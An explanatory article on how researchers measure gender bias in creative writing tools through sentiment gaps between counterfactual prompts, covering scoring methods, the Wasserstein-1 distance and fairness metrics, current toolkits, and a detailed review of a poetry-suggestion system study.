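# Gender bias in creative language systems: how the sentiment of suggested text changes with the people named in a prompt

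## What does it mean for a writing tool to treat women and men differently?

A creative language system is software that suggests text for a poem, story, song lyric or similar work. It continues what the user has typed, and the user keeps, changes or discards the suggestion. Such a system has a gender bias if its suggestions differ systematically depending on whether the prompt mentions women or men. Much of the research concerns whether the suggestions for one group are gloomier than those for the other, because software can score this automatically for large amounts of text.

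The subject is fairly young. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on biased text generation, found little on stories or poems. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories written by AI, describes short stories as a frequent test case for audits of gender bias, even among researchers with no particular interest in fiction.

### Generators and retrievers

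A generator writes a new suggestion one word at a time, using a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and the other chatbots that people now ask for stories are generators. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave sentence openings to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One continuation of "The man worked as" was "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart", and one continuation of "The woman worked as" was "a prostitute under the name of Hariya".

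A retriever searches a stock of finished lines for the ones that best follow the line the user has just typed. DopeLearning, a rap-lyrics tool from 2016, used lines from existing raps. Google's Verse by Verse uses lines in the style of 22 classic American poets. Uthus, Voitovich and Mical (2021) report in *Augmenting Poetry Composition with Verse by Verse* that language models wrote its 26.9 million lines in advance. The software turns the user's latest line into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for the stored lines, and shows the best-scoring lines that fit the chosen rhyme and syllable count. Sheng and Uthus (2020) tested an earlier system of the same design in *Investigating Societal Biases in a Poetry Composition System*. Its suggestions included "Hide in the shame of their loveless men" for "The women" and "Looked the warm day in their manly way" for "The men".

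A retriever is easier to check for bias in one respect, because its stock of text can be read before anyone uses the tool. A slant can come only from the stock or from how the software ranks it. A generator produces text only when prompted, and the same prompt will usually give different text the next time.

### Putting a number on tone

Sentiment is how positive or negative the language of a text is. Researchers measure it as a number, the sentiment score, using a word list, a trained classifier or people's ratings.

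VADER is a well-known word list. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms, had ten people rate each one from −4 to +4, and kept about 7,500. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. A few rules then adjust the total. Exclamation marks and words like "extremely" strengthen a score, a negation just before a word flips its sign, and "but" multiplies the scores before it by 0.5 and those after it by 1.5. So "The food here is great, but the service is horrible" comes to 0.5 × 3.1 − 1.5 × 2.5, or −2.2, which the software then converts to a scale from −1 to +1. Hutto and Gilbert designed VADER with tweets in mind. A line of verse that contains none of the listed words scores zero, however bleak it is.

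A trained classifier learns from examples instead. BERT, a language model from Google, processes a whole sentence at once, and researchers adapt it to a task by training it on texts labelled with the right answers. Sheng and Uthus adapted it to poetry using 1,550 lines of old verse labelled by two people. The classifier learned from lines on which both agreed, such as "with pale blue berries. in these peaceful shades" (positive) and "it flows so long as falls the rain" (neither positive nor negative). A classifier like this can pick up the tone of a line in which no single word is obviously happy or sad, but its scores can't easily be traced to a reason, whereas anyone can check a word list.

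Both methods imitate human judgement, so researchers also ask people directly. The instructions Sheng and colleagues wrote for their raters help show what sentiment covers. Raters had to judge the language and not the opinion, so "Evolution makes no sense" is negative whatever the rater thinks of evolution. They also had to give the answer that most people would give. Wording alone could decide the rating. "Finland won against Russia" is positive, "Russia lost to Finland" is negative, and a bare report of three goals to none is neither, though all three could describe the same match.

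Sentiment scales differ between studies. On VADER's final scale, 0 is neutral. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the most negative score.

### The counterfactual pair

Researchers look for gender bias by comparing a tool's outputs for a counterfactual pair, because a single text's score isn't enough to detect a difference in treatment. The two prompts in a pair are identical except for the demographic term, the word that names a group of people. Huang and colleagues' rule is to replace every word tied to one group, such as "he", "his", "husband" or "Paul", with its counterpart for the other group and leave all the other words alone. Researchers then run both prompts many times and compare the scores. If a difference persists over many runs, the swapped words are the likely cause,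 because nothing else in the prompt has changed.

The same procedure works for attributes other than gender. Huang and colleagues had GPT-2 continue a sentence about a friend 1,000 times with the friend as a baker and 1,000 times with the friend as an accountant. The continuations about the baker were more positive overall.

Social scientists were testing for bias by changing the name on a document long before language models. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications to thousands of job openings, and those under names like Emily or Greg drew 50% more callbacks than those under names like Lakisha or Jamal. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) place *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of OpenAI's own models, in that tradition. They note that a first name can suggest race, religion and age as well as gender, so a careless swap tests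 several things at once. A chatbot's answers also vary by chance, so it might recommend nursing to Mary and medicine to John on one run and the reverse on the next. Eloundou and colleagues therefore count the cases in both directions, subtract the reversed stereotypes from the expected ones, and treat the difference as evidence of bias.

### What counts as bias, and whom it harms

This literature uses "bias" in two senses, one statistical and one with more moral weight. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) use the statistical sense. They count texts about women and men as biased if a classifier can tell them apart by anything other than pronouns, names and other openly gendered words. Sheng and Uthus use the moral sense, defining bias as "unequal social perceptions of different socially-defined groups of people". Later studies of suggested text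 mostly have this second sense in mind to some extent, even when they report only a numerical difference.

A perception is in the mind of a reader, though, and no program can read it off a line of verse. So Sheng and Uthus use the sentiment of the suggestions as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing they care about. The reasoning is that if mentions of women keep bringing up gloomy lines and mentions of men keep bringing up cheerful ones, the tool spreads unequal associations with the two groups. That is plausible, but it is a step of inference, and the stand-in is imperfect. (Sheng had already worked on a different measure, regard, which tracks how favourably a text makes the reader see the group it mentions.)

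*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and criticised many for not explaining why the behaviour they measure is harmful, or to whom. It sorted the papers using a now-standard distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists.

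Any harm a biased poetry tool does is representational, meaning that it lies in how a group is portrayed, rather than allocational, such as denying someone a loan. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats representational harm as a precursor to allocational harm, and Sheng and Uthus likewise describe a path from stereotypes through discrimination to unequal job opportunities. That path may well exist, but Blodgett and colleagues found that few papers study it. About a fifth of the 146 papers they reviewed gave allocational harm as a motive, and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. They advised treating representational harm as harmful in its own right, since the way people talk about a group helps keep it in a subordinate position. This approach seems better suited to creative tools, because the studies of poems and stories have no evidence about employers or banks.

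### Three people in one request

Suppose a man called Anthony asks a chatbot for a story about a fisherman to read to his daughter at bedtime. The story could change with the gender of the fisherman, the daughter or Anthony, and a study that varies only one of these gives little evidence about the other two.

Dinan and colleagues drew this distinction for conversation, where they separate the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking. Their grounds came from linguistics. People choose different adjectives for women and for men, they adjust their speech to whoever is listening, and they present themselves differently depending on who they are. The authors' own classifiers gave some support to keeping the roles apart. One that had learned to recognise the gender of the person under discussion was right about 70% of the time at that task. On the gender of the addressee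 it was right 44% of the time, no better than a guess. (It did carry over to the gender of the speaker, at 68%, so the roles are not wholly independent.)

Most of the evidence concerns the person written about. Sheng and colleagues give a practical reason in their survey: the mention of the group and the signs of bias are both in the text. With a tool like Verse by Verse, the person written about is also nearly the only thing to study, because the software works from the previous line, the choice of poets and the form of the poem. It has no information about the user or the intended reader unless the line supplies some.

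Researchers have more recently studied the person the text is for. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models for bedtime stories in which a storyteller addresses either a daughter or a son. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same within each pair. Across pairs, they varied the family's country of origin (35 countries) and the storyteller (12, including mothers, grandfathers and aunts). The words "daughter" and "son" identify the listener, but they don't indicate whether the child likes astronomy or animals, or who the hero is.

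A stored name can reveal a user's gender to a chatbot. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards the user "first-person fairness", as distinct from third-person fairness towards people whom a system ranks or judges, such as job applicants. They took real opening messages to ChatGPT and regenerated the replies under different user names. This isolates the effect of the name but, as they acknowledge, leaves out differences in the topics and writing styles that women and men may bring to a chatbot. The user's gender can also influence the gender of the person written about. One of their examples of a possible difference is a story whose main character shares the gender of the user who asked for it.

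### Why creative tools, and why they are a hard case

Sheng and Uthus argue that creative software deserves attention because of how people use it, and they contrast it with software that answers a query or finds every relevant name in a document. People write poems to express themselves and to share them, teachers use poetry in education, and therapists use it in treatment. A tool meant to show students other people's perspectives could instead reinforce stereotypes about those people.

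Users of Verse by Verse can accept a suggested line or edit it, and then save the finished poem. If someone accepts a slanted line, it becomes part of their own work, and later readers cannot tell where it came from.

Open-ended requests also leave more choices to the model. Eloundou and colleagues sorted chats into 66 tasks and found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs overall. The highest rates were in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The other models in the study stayed below 1% on every task. These percentages are small and come from models released in 2024 or earlier, but the ranking of tasks makes sense because a story, unlike a sum, has no single right answer, and the model has to choose the hero, the hero's job and the ending.

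The same freedom makes bias difficult to define. Where a task has correct answers, a researcher can check whether the software makes more mistakes for women than for men. Sheng and colleagues note that open-ended text has no correct answers to check against, so researchers use proxies such as sentiment instead. But an unwarranted gloomy sentence about a woman, which would be an error in factual writing, may be the best line in a poem. An elegy should be sad, and the designers of Verse by Verse still wanted it to answer a dark line with another dark line, even though they took steps to make its suggestions more positive. A negative score is therefore not a defect in itself, but it needs explaining when it keeps turning up for one group and not the other while the rest of the prompt stays the same.

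Even then, people can disagree about whether the tool has done anything wrong. Eloundou and colleagues see a case for ignoring the gender a name suggests, since names are an unreliable guide to gender, but also a case for some personalisation if users benefit from it. For stories, Muthukumarana and colleagues propose that when a prompt leaves a child's interests open, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities and roles that the stories present. This standard allows variation, as well as personalisation based on what the parent wrote. A single princess story for a daughter would meet it, but a tool would not if it left explorers out of most daughters' stories over a thousand requests. Someone would have to read many of the stories to find that pattern.

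Sentiment can also mislead about a single sentence. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a person who, "known for his kindness, had died alone". The language is negative, and a sentiment score should reflect that, but the sentence describes the man favorably.

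## How is a sentiment gap calculated?

A sentiment gap is the difference in sentiment scores between a tool's outputs for one demographic term and its outputs for another. There are several ways to calculate it, and whether a gap appears can depend on the method.

### From templates to scores

Much later work borrows its design from Huang and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind. They began by writing ten templates for each attribute they studied. A template is the start of a sentence, with a slot for the demographic term. To study gender, they filled the slot in templates such as "My coworker, [name], is a" and "In this movie, [name] is" with 17 female first names (such as Molly, Emily and Raven) and 17 male ones (such as Jake, Scott and Jamal). They also tested 29 occupations and 10 countries.

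Filling every slot gives 340 prompts for names, 290 for occupations and 100 for countries. The language model continued each prompt 1,000 times, producing about 730,000 continuations per model. Each continuation was 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the researchers then removed unfinished sentences.

With only a few outputs per prompt, chance differences could be larger than any real gap. CVS Health's *Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, a guide to the American health company's software for testing language models, gives an example using prompts that differ only in the ethnic group they mention. The replies to one pair of prompts, "media limited?" and "media accurate?", had scores that differed by 0.655 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the distance between the two groups over the whole set of prompts was about 0.01.

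Huang and colleagues then scored every continuation on their scale from 0 to 1 using three classifiers: Google's commercial sentiment service, a version of BERT, and a word counter. The counter divides the number of positive opinion words by the number of all opinion words, so a sentence with two positive words and one negative word scores 0.67. A sentence with no opinion words scores 0.5. The counter is crude, but its list contains only opinion words, whereas the commercial service may itself score groups differently.

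### Comparing two sets of scores

Suppose a tool produces five outputs for term A, which score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and five for term B, which score 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. (A real study would have hundreds or thousands of each.)

The simplest comparison is the difference in mean sentiment between outputs about A and outputs about B. If both means are 0.5, the gap is zero. The difference also shows direction: if A's mean were 0.6, A's outputs would be more positive by 0.1. But it can't detect a difference in spread. The means can be equal even if someone who writes about A gets both bleak and glowing suggestions, while someone who writes about B gets only lukewarm ones. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which a model whose answers rate 0 out of 10 half the time and 10 the other half has the same mean as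 a model whose answers always rate 5.

Another option is to pick a threshold and compare the shares of outputs that score above it. With a threshold of 0.65, 40% of A's outputs count as positive and none of B's do, a gap of 40 percentage points in A's favour. With a threshold of 0.35, the shares are 60% for A and 100% for B, an equally large gap in B's favour. At 0.5 the shares are equal. A threshold makes sense when it matches something the tool does. For example, a tool that hid every suggestion scoring below 0.35 would hide two of A's five and none of B's. Otherwise the choice is arbitrary, and in this example it determines which group seems to be treated better.

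The Wasserstein-1 distance removes the choice by using all the thresholds. It is the difference between the two shares, without its sign, averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1:

$$W_1(P_A, P_B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{U}[0,1]} \left| \, p(S_A > \tau) - p(S_B > \tau) \, \right|$$

Here *S* with a subscript is the score of an output for that term, and *P* with the same subscript is the distribution of those scores. The threshold is τ, and *p*(*S* > τ) is the share of outputs that score above it. The symbol 𝔼, with its subscript, means the average when every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

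The table below shows the calculation for the ten scores above. The last column is the size of the difference multiplied by the width of the range of thresholds over which it holds.

| Threshold | A above | B above | A minus B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 80% | 100% | −20 points | 0.04 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 60% | 100% | −40 points | 0.04 |
| 0.4 to 0.45 | 60% | 80% | −20 points | 0.01 |
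| 0.45 to 0.5 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.6 | 40% | 20% | +20 points | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 40% | 0% | +40 points | 0.04 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 20% | 0% | +20 points | 0.04 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.18. If the calculation kept the minus signs, they would cancel to zero, which is the difference in means. The Wasserstein-1 distance is therefore closely related to the difference in means, but it doesn't let opposite differences offset each other.

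When both lists are equally long, a quicker way to get the same number is to sort each list and pair the scores in order from lowest to highest. The pairs here differ by 0.3, 0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, an average of 0.18. This is how far, on average, the scores in one list would have to move to match the other.

Many other measures of the distance between distributions ignore the order of the scores. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with people's, uses Wasserstein-1 because it takes order into account. Moving an answer from "strongly agree" to "agree" adds less to the distance than moving it to "strongly disagree", while some common alternatives treat both moves as equally large. The same reasoning applies to sentiment, where a change from 0.5 to 0.55 hardly matters but a change to 0.9 does.

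The main weakness of the Wasserstein-1 distance is that it has no direction. It would be 0.18 whether B's scores were all 0.18 higher than A's or all 0.18 lower. In the worked example it is also 0.18, even though the two terms have the same mean score. A study that reports only this distance doesn't show which group the tool treats worse, so it needs to report the means too. If the distance equals the size of the difference in means, one group does at least as well as the other at every threshold. If the distance is larger, as in the worked example, each group does better over some range of thresholds.

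### From one pair to a whole study

A study with ten templates and dozens of terms produces many of these distances. Huang and colleagues summarise them with two measures, which they call individual fairness and group fairness. Despite the names, lower numbers mean less bias on both.

Average individual fairness is the mean distance over all templates and all pairs of groups. In slightly simplified notation:

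$$\text{I.F.} = \frac{2}{M K (K-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{a < b} W_1(P_{m,a}, P_{m,b})$$

*M* is the number of templates, here 10, and *m* is any one of them. *K* is the number of values the attribute can take (2 for gender, 10 for countries, 29 for occupations). The letters *a* and *b* stand for two different values, such as baker and accountant, and "*a* < *b*" means that each pair counts once. *P* with subscripts *m* and *a* is the distribution of scores for template *m* filled in with value *a*. Each template has *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so the fraction in front turns the sum into an average, which for occupations covers 4,060 distances. The name comes from an older idea in research on fair algorithms, that similar individuals should get similar treatment. Here the two prompts in a counterfactual pair count as similar.

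Total group fairness first pools the outputs from all the templates:

$$\text{G.F.} = \sum_{a=1}^{K} W_1(P_a, P_*)$$

*P* with subscript *a* is now the distribution of all scores for group *a* across all templates, and *P* with an asterisk is the distribution of all scores for all groups. The total is the sum of each group's distance from the overall distribution.

Individual and group fairness can differ because pooling lets gaps cancel. If one template always gives women a score of 0.6 and men 0.5, and another does the reverse, each template has a distance of 0.1, so individual fairness is 0.1. After pooling, half the scores for each gender are 0.5 and half are 0.6, so group fairness is zero. Individual fairness is the better summary when the concern is users who write only one kind of prompt and experience the gap in that template, while group fairness is better for a slant across a tool's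 whole output.

Other researchers summarise the distances differently. Berrayana and colleagues subtract the largest distance between any two groups from 1, so a higher score means less bias. Two genders have only one distance between them, but their 31 nationalities make 465 pairs, and the largest of 465 distances will tend to be large even if the model treats most nationalities alike. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compares several groups of pronouns at once. For each template, it calculates how far the sentiment scores for the different pronouns lie from their average, ignoring sign. It then averages this over the templates and subtracts the result from 1. This is a convenient way to include people who use pronouns other than "he" and "she", but again the final number doesn't show which group had the more negative text.

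### How large was the gender effect?

Huang and colleagues applied their two measures to language models that they had trained themselves, since the training text of GPT-2 was not public. One learned from about 28,000 Wikipedia articles and the other, roughly eight times larger, from 14.6 million news articles. The 2019 version of their paper gives these results for the models before any attempt to reduce the bias, using scores from Google's sentiment service:

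| Attribute | Groups | News, individual | News, group | Wikipedia, individual | Wikipedia, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (names) | 2 | 0.0161 | 0.0090 | 0.0177 | 0.0057 |
| Occupation | 29 | 0.0196 | 0.327 | 0.0165 | 0.262 |
| Country | 10 | 0.0210 | 0.142 | 0.0108 | 0.033 |

Group fairness is a sum over groups, so the totals make the gender gap look small beside the gaps for attributes with more groups. For the news model, the total for occupations is 36 times the total for names, mostly because there are 29 occupations but only two genders. Dividing each total by the number of groups minus one gives the average distance between one group and all the others combined, assuming groups of equal size. The subtraction corrects for each group being part of the overall distribution it is compared with. The news model's averages are 0.009 for gender, 0.012 for occupations and 0.016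 for countries. The Wikipedia model's are 0.006, 0.009 and 0.004, respectively.

Gender had a smaller effect than occupation in both models, but not by a large factor. The order is the same with the word counter. With either scorer, country had a larger effect than gender in the news model and a smaller one in the Wikipedia model. The choice of countries probably contributes to this difference, since five of the ten were Syria, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Pakistan, and news stories about several of them are often about war.

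The individual figures are already averages, so they need no such adjustment. By this measure, gender is close to the other attributes in the news model and highest of the three in the Wikipedia model. But the individual figures also include more chance variation. The Wasserstein-1 distance can't be negative, so random differences push it up. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, two batches of 1,000 scores from the same prompt would be about 0.014 apart on average. The group figure for gender is much less affected because it combines ten templates and 17 names on each side. It is the better guide to the size of the gender effect, though it could miss gaps that run in opposite directions in different templates.

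These distances are all small on a scale from 0 to 1. They also have no direction, so they don't show whether the female or the male names led to more positive text.

The sentiment distance between GPT-2's continuations for the baker and the accountant was 0.13, in the baker's favour. The average over all pairs of occupations in the news model was about 0.02, so this pair is not typical. Part of the difference may come from the choice of model. Huang and colleagues also ran their full set of tests on GPT-2, and in most cases it had larger distances than either of the models they had trained. They suggest this may be because GPT-2 learned from web pages.

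These numbers can't be meaningfully compared with distances from a different scorer. When the word counter scores the same sentences from the news model, the individual figure for names rises from 0.0161 to 0.0259. The counter gives a sentence with a single opinion word either 0 or 1, so the counter's scores are further apart.

### Scoring a ranked list

The calculation is different for a retriever, which returns a ranked list of existing lines. Unless the software includes some randomness, the same prompt always returns the same list, so repeating it adds no evidence. To get more evidence, researchers have to use more templates and more demographic terms. They must also decide how many of the top lines to score, a number usually called *K* (unrelated to the number of groups above), and whether to give higher-ranked lines more weight.

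Suppose a retriever returns the same five lines for "The woman" and "The man", but in reverse order. The sentiment scores from top to bottom are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 for the woman, and 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the man.

| Lines scored | Mean for "The woman" | Mean for "The man" | Gap in favour of "The man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top line only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Top three | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
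| All five, equal weight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All five, weighted by rank | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.21 |

The last row gives the top line a weight of 5/15, the next 4/15, and so on down to 1/15. The Wasserstein-1 distance over all five lines, weighted equally, is also zero because the two sets of scores are identical. But a user who sees three suggestions and usually takes the first would have a very different experience with the two prompts. The sensible choice of *K* is the number of lines the tool displays. Weighting by rank is reasonable if people tend to pick from the top, which researchers can check in records of what users choose.

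The weights in that row come from one of three measures for comparing recommendation lists that Bouchard (2024) describes in *Bring Your Own Prompts*. Jaccard-K divides the number of items that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. SERP-K also measures overlap but gives more weight to items near the top, and PRAG-K checks whether pairs of items appear in the same order in both lists. In the example, Jaccard-K and SERP-K would both give a perfect score of 1, because every line appears in both lists. PRAG-K would give 0. These measures can show that a demographic term changes the ranking, but they can't replace a sentiment gap because they don't measure tone, and two lists with no lines in common might be equally cheerful.

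### What current toolkits calculate

The Wasserstein-1 distance is still in use. LangFair, the CVS Health software mentioned above, is a free Python library for testing language models on a company's own prompts. Version 0.8.0, available in May 2026, includes the distance under the name "strict counterfactual sentiment parity", with credit to Huang and colleagues. The strict version is the default, but users can choose a "weak" version that compares the shares of outputs above a threshold. The weak version's default threshold is 0.5, the same threshold at which the gap disappears in the worked example.

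LangFair compares two pooled lists of outputs, so opposite gaps in different prompts can cancel out, as they can in group fairness. Its guide recommends at least 1,000 prompts that mention the groups being compared, and the software generates 25 responses to each by default. It originally scored sentiment only with VADER, but version 0.5.1 added a trained classifier, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of LangFair*.

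Bouchard used LangFair on five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with several sets of prompts. One set had 78 open-ended pairs modelled on Huang and colleagues' templates, such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as". Distances on these pairs ranged from 0.000 for GPT-4o to 0.016 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Another set had 96 prompts, focused on gender stereotypes, that gave an opinion about a group and asked whether the model agreed. GPT-4o mini had a distance of 0.003 on the open-ended pairs and 0.137 on the stereotype prompts. A low distance on one set of prompts is poor evidence of a low distance on another, and templates about jobs may not reveal much about a tool for writing sonnets. Bouchard therefore advises testing a system on prompts like those its users will write.

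Berrayana and colleagues also reused the design in 2025, with ten templates for gender, 20 female and 20 male names, and words such as "girl" and "guy". They compared the result with two other kinds of bias test on five models. Google's Flan-T5-XL showed the most gender bias by sentiment distance but the least when another language model judged the answers to loaded questions about women and men. The two tests use different prompts and measure different things, so some disagreement is to be expected.

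Other toolkits score sentiment without calculating a gap, or don't measure sentiment at all. Inspect Evals' *BOLD*, part of a collection of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a model 23,679 sentence openings and scores the continuations with VADER from −1 to +1, counting 0.5 and above as positive and −0.5 and below as negative. Its sample report for GPT-4o mini, from July 2025, gives a mean of 0.915 for all the gender prompts together, without separating women from men. Splitting the scores by gender would still mix the effect of gender with differences in the people's jobs and lives, because the openings aren't counterfactual pairs. One begins "Paul Sand is an American actor and" and another is about Melody Anderson, a Canadian social worker. FairLangProc's *Metrics*, the documentation of another Python library, lists three measures for generated text, all of which look for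 harmful or stereotypical words rather than sentiment.

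## What did the study of a poetry composition system find?

Sheng and Uthus measured the tone of the lines a poetry tool suggested after a line mentioning a group of people, then tried to make those suggestions less negative. The average suggestion was almost exactly neutral before their changes and slightly more positive afterward. They didn't report whether women or men got the more positive lines, and the few examples they printed conflict on this.

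### How the tool chose its lines

*First Steps Towards Collaborative Poetry Generation* (Uthus, Voitovich and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool's first version, which made its stored lines by cutting classic American poems into three-word pieces and joining pieces that overlapped by two words. Many of the results were nonsense, so the researchers trained classifiers to throw out the worst. After a user wrote "Batman riding a dolphin up high", the tool's next line was "Mad in the path of the scene of life". By the time of the bias study, a language model trained on classic poems wrote the lines instead.

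Sheng and Uthus focused instead on the part of the tool that ranks the stored lines. It is a dual encoder, a pair of neural networks that each turn a line of verse into a vector, here a list of 500 numbers. One network handles the line the user has just written and the other the stored lines. A stored line's score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers at each matching position and adding up the results.

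$$S(x, y) = \mathbf{h}_x^\mathsf{T} \mathbf{h}_y$$

Here *x* is the user's line, *y* is a stored line, and **h** is the vector for each line. The raised T is standard notation for this kind of multiplication. If the vectors were only two numbers long, say (0.5, −0.2) and (0.6, 0.1), the score would be 0.30 − 0.02, or 0.28. The tool suggests the lines with the highest scores.

The networks learn from pairs of consecutive lines in old poems, 100 pairs at a time. For each first line, the line that really came next is the right answer, and the second lines of the other 99 pairs serve as wrong answers. The scores then give an estimate of how likely each candidate is to come next:

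$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp S(x, y)}{\exp S(x, y_1) + \exp S(x, y_2) + \dots + \exp S(x, y_K)}$$

*K* is the number of candidates, and "exp" raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the score that follows. This makes every score positive and exaggerates the differences between them. Comparing a line with the whole stock would be more exact but far too slow during training.

Training adjusts the networks to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss is the average, over all the pairs in a batch, of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer:

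$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\log \hat{p}(y_1 \mid x_1) + \log \hat{p}(y_2 \mid x_2) + \dots + \log \hat{p}(y_K \mid x_K)}{K}$$

The *x* and *y* with the same number are the two lines of one pair, and each of the *K* pairs supplies one candidate. Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first is the right answer. Its estimated probability is 0.67, and the loss for that pair is 0.41. If training raises the right answer's score to 4, its probability rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07. In practice, training also treats the user's own line as a wrong answer, which improved the suggestions in early experiments.

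These formulas don't measure tone. The loss falls whenever the networks get better at matching lines to the lines that followed them in the old poems. If poets tended to follow a mention of women with something sad, ranking sad lines highly after "The women" would lower the loss. The tool could therefore treat women and men differently even if its stock of lines were balanced.

Sheng and Uthus tried to make the stored lines more balanced by swapping the female and male pronouns and adding the results, so that a line about "his" sorrow would also appear as a line about "her" sorrow. The swap seems to have been mechanical. "Her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", which probably explains suggestions such as "Burns up every atom on him tongue". Words like "womanhood" and "manly" were left unchanged. Even so, the swap should have removed much of the difference between stored lines about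 women and those about men, so the ranking is the likelier source of any gap.

### The tone of the training poems

The scores in the study come from the classifier that Sheng and Uthus trained on hand-labelled verse. Labelling the verse was hard. The two labellers' agreement was 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They could also mark a line as mixed or as making no sense. After Sheng and Uthus dropped those lines, along with the ones on which the labellers disagreed, 1,052 of the 1,550 remained. (The public version is slightly larger. TensorFlow's *poem_sentiment*, a catalogue page for the dataset, lists 1,101 lines. The extra 49 are probably mixed ones, since the description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, includes that label.)

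The classifier correctly labelled 88 of the 104 lines held back for testing, or 84.6%. But two-thirds of those lines are neutral, so even a program that called every line neutral would be right 66% of the time. The test also used only lines that were clear enough for two people to agree on. The classifier may well do worse on other poetry, and worse still on the half-grammatical lines that the tool produces.

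The pairs of lines used to train the ranking networks have this mix of tones:

| First line of the pair | Number of pairs | Next line negative | Next line neutral | Next line positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a group of people | about 8,000 | 25% | 63% | 13% |
| Does not | about 319,000 | 13% | 79% | 8% |

Sheng and Uthus point out that negative lines are nearly twice as common after a mention of a group, which they see as an opportunity for bias. But positive lines are also more common after such a mention, at 13% against 8%. Poets apparently wrote with more feeling of both kinds when there were people in the poem. Among next lines with any tone, roughly two-thirds are negative after a mention of a group, compared with a little over 60% otherwise.

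If a negative line counts as −1, a neutral one as 0 and a positive one as +1, the average is −0.12 after a mention of a group and −0.05 elsewhere. Lines that follow a mention of a group are therefore only modestly more negative on average, and the near-doubling of negative lines makes the difference look larger than it is. The 8,000 pairs combine every kind of group, so these figures can't show whether the results differ between women and men.

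### The test

Each prompt was "The" followed by the name of a group of people or an animal. The 25 groups included "woman", "man", "girl", "boy", "latina" and "latino", and the rest were mostly racial, national and religious groups, such as "african", "chinese person" and "buddhist". The 24 animals, from dogs and cats to lobsters and bison, were included for comparison. Each name appeared in the singular and the plural, making 50 prompts about people and 48 about animals.

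Sheng and Uthus used the classifier to score the top 50 suggestions for each prompt on a scale from −1 to +1, since a user who dislikes the first suggestions can ask for others. Two human raters looked only at the top ten, because more would have overwhelmed them.

The classifier gave the original tool's suggestions an average score of 0.01 for groups of people and −0.01 for animals, so they were no more negative about people than about animals. This is a little surprising because in the training poems, the lines following a mention of a group were the more negative ones. The comparison with the poems isn't exact, though, since the classifier may score the tool's odd English differently from a real poem.

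The average for the prompts about people covers 25 groups. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual results typically lie from their average, was 0.12, so some groups must have had noticeably more positive suggestions than others. Part of that spread is chance, and the published averages don't show which groups had the most or least positive suggestions.

### Cheering up the training poems

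To address the bias, Sheng and Uthus rewrote some of the sad lines in the training poems and then retrained the ranking networks. Deleting the lines would have been simpler, but copyright makes usable poetry scarce, and they didn't want to shrink their collection.

They used style transfer, which changes a text's tone while keeping its content roughly the same. Their program followed the Delete, Retrieve, Generate method, which Juncen Li and colleagues published in 2018. In one line, "by those whose wrongs his soul had moved", the program deleted "wrongs", a word typical of negative lines, and retrieved "tender memory" from a positive line with similar wording. It then generated the new line "by those tender memory whose his own soul had moved".

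Other lines came out better. "Like warring giants angry huge and cruel" became "like giants huge and sweet". "The angel passed away" became "the sweet singer angel passed away", which is only somewhat more cheerful because the angel still dies.

Two people rated 181 of these rewrites from 1 to 5. The average scores were 3.44 for fluency, 2.42 for how much of the meaning survived, and 2.22 for how much more positive the line had become, where 1 meant no more positive at all. The lines lost much of their meaning and became only slightly more positive. Sheng and Uthus consider the lost meaning more acceptable in a tool meant to inspire, which seems fair, but the small change in tone limits what the remedy could achieve.

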